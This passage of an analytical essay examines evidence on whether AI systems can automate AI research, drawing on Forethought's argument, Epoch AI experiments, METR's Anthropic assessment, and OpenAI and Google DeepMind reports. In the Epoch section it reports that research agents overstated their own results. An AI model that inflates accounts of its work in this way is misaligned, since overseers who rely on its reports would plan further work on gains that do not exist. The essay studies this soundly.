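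The argument therefore depends on whether the burden of poor sample efficiency stays constant. Forethought thinks it will, because every new technique arrives without a human literature, and a system that can master one such technique can probably master the next. But the first inventions may resemble the Transformer closely enough for existing tutorials to help, while later ones may not. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time this phase takes. It considers compute the more serious threat because some improvements work only in larger training runs, and the need for such runs could stop the acceleration altogether.

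### Inventing a better learner

Forethought sees the goal of all this research as finding a method that learns from real work as efficiently as people do. It lists four routes: better training algorithms, more capable learning within a session, training data that AI systems generate from real data, and a wide search for entirely new approaches. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their big world hypothesis implies that no simulator can contain enough of the world.

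Reed asked how anyone could develop such a method away from real work. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer well, even though trained networks transfer badly. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer was first used for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people also use it for string theory. A company could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems before trying it on real jobs.

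The examples are only partly reassuring. AlphaZero's algorithm moved easily from chess to Go because both games have exact rules and a clear winner. It can't learn to run a restaurant, which has neither. The Transformer is better evidence, although it needed huge amounts of data in each new field. Human learning is the best example, but evolution tested it on real problems for millions of years, and Reed says a data centre lacks that kind of practice. An algorithm that transfers widely among tasks with quick, clear feedback can still fail on other tasks, and Forethought's proposed tests mostly have quick, clear feedback.

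If the method does transfer, real data might come quickly. A thousand people in one occupation could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, yielding about 330 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most jobs within a year of the rapid phase, provided companies don't refuse to share what they know. However, four months of recordings would show how people work but not results that take longer to appear, such as how a restaurant does in its second year.

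On this account, generated practice, extra compute and copying have to replace human-like learning only in AI research, and only until AI systems can invent a better way to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes the labs' plan for the less predictable jobs in the same way, but leaves open whether inefficient learners can invent an efficient one.

### AI systems as inventors of methods

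Epoch AI has tested almost exactly this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for improving a model's training, and compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen, the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues. That method aims to improve sample efficiency, so the test is relevant to both Forethought's hope and Greenblatt's premise about AI research.

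The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. Two newer models did better without fully matching the method, but they had already learned about it in training. The agents also overstated their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a shorter account of the study, is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If an automated laboratory relied on such reports, it would base its next experiments on gains that didn't exist.

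The comparison is demanding because published methods are the successes left over from many failed ideas, and a good human researcher with the same budget might not have found this one either. It also covers only one method. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a different test that supports the same conclusion. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. A companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, attributes this failure to a lack of creativity and judgement. It warns that even if better training fixes these weaknesses, compute or the need for data from real-world experiments may limit progress next.

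One would expect this pattern from the training, since it is much easier to generate bugs to fix than to build a grader that can judge whether a research question was worth asking.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

AI systems can speed up research a great deal even if they can't do all of it. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

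Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

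If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, progress without it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI speeds it up by a further factor of about 1.6. A simple model shows how much work that requires. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f)

A factor of 1.6 corresponds to AI doing a little under two-fifths of the work. A factor of ten would require 90 per cent, and the remaining tenth would then determine how fast the work went. The model is crude, since AI also lets a lab attempt experiments it would otherwise have skipped. But it explains how METR's estimate can be right even though agents do badly at inventing methods, because they can write the code and run the experiments while people supply the ideas.

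OpenAI's account of its own research fits this too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. It also lists tasks that are hard to automate as a possible constraint, because they take up a growing share of researchers' time. However, the ratio measures effort, not output, so it would include any time agents spend on bad ideas.

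METR's assessment gives Greenblatt's argument its best evidence so far that systems with poor sample efficiency can do much of AI research. It doesn't establish that they can do the rest, because it concerns tasks with clear specifications, where generated practice works best. Reed would expect progress on those tasks to exaggerate progress elsewhere. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

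METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the data cover only about one doubling of the pace, which is too little to tell a steady climb from a one-off gain when agents became good at coding. Measurement is also getting harder, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find this for publicly available models too in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

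### Google DeepMind's account

A second laboratory reported less dramatic results in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

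The message had changed by the end of November. In an interview reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. The company released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. He said AI systems now help to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find faults, but he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

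The two statements may both be accurate, since the later models came out after the safety report and "a major factor" is not a measurement. The companies also had different incentives, because one had to justify releasing a model in its safety report and the other could use a newspaper interview to impress customers and investors. The October figures are more informative because the company specified what it measured. They count against any claim that having AI write most of the code is enough to speed up research, and so against equating automated coding with automated AI research.
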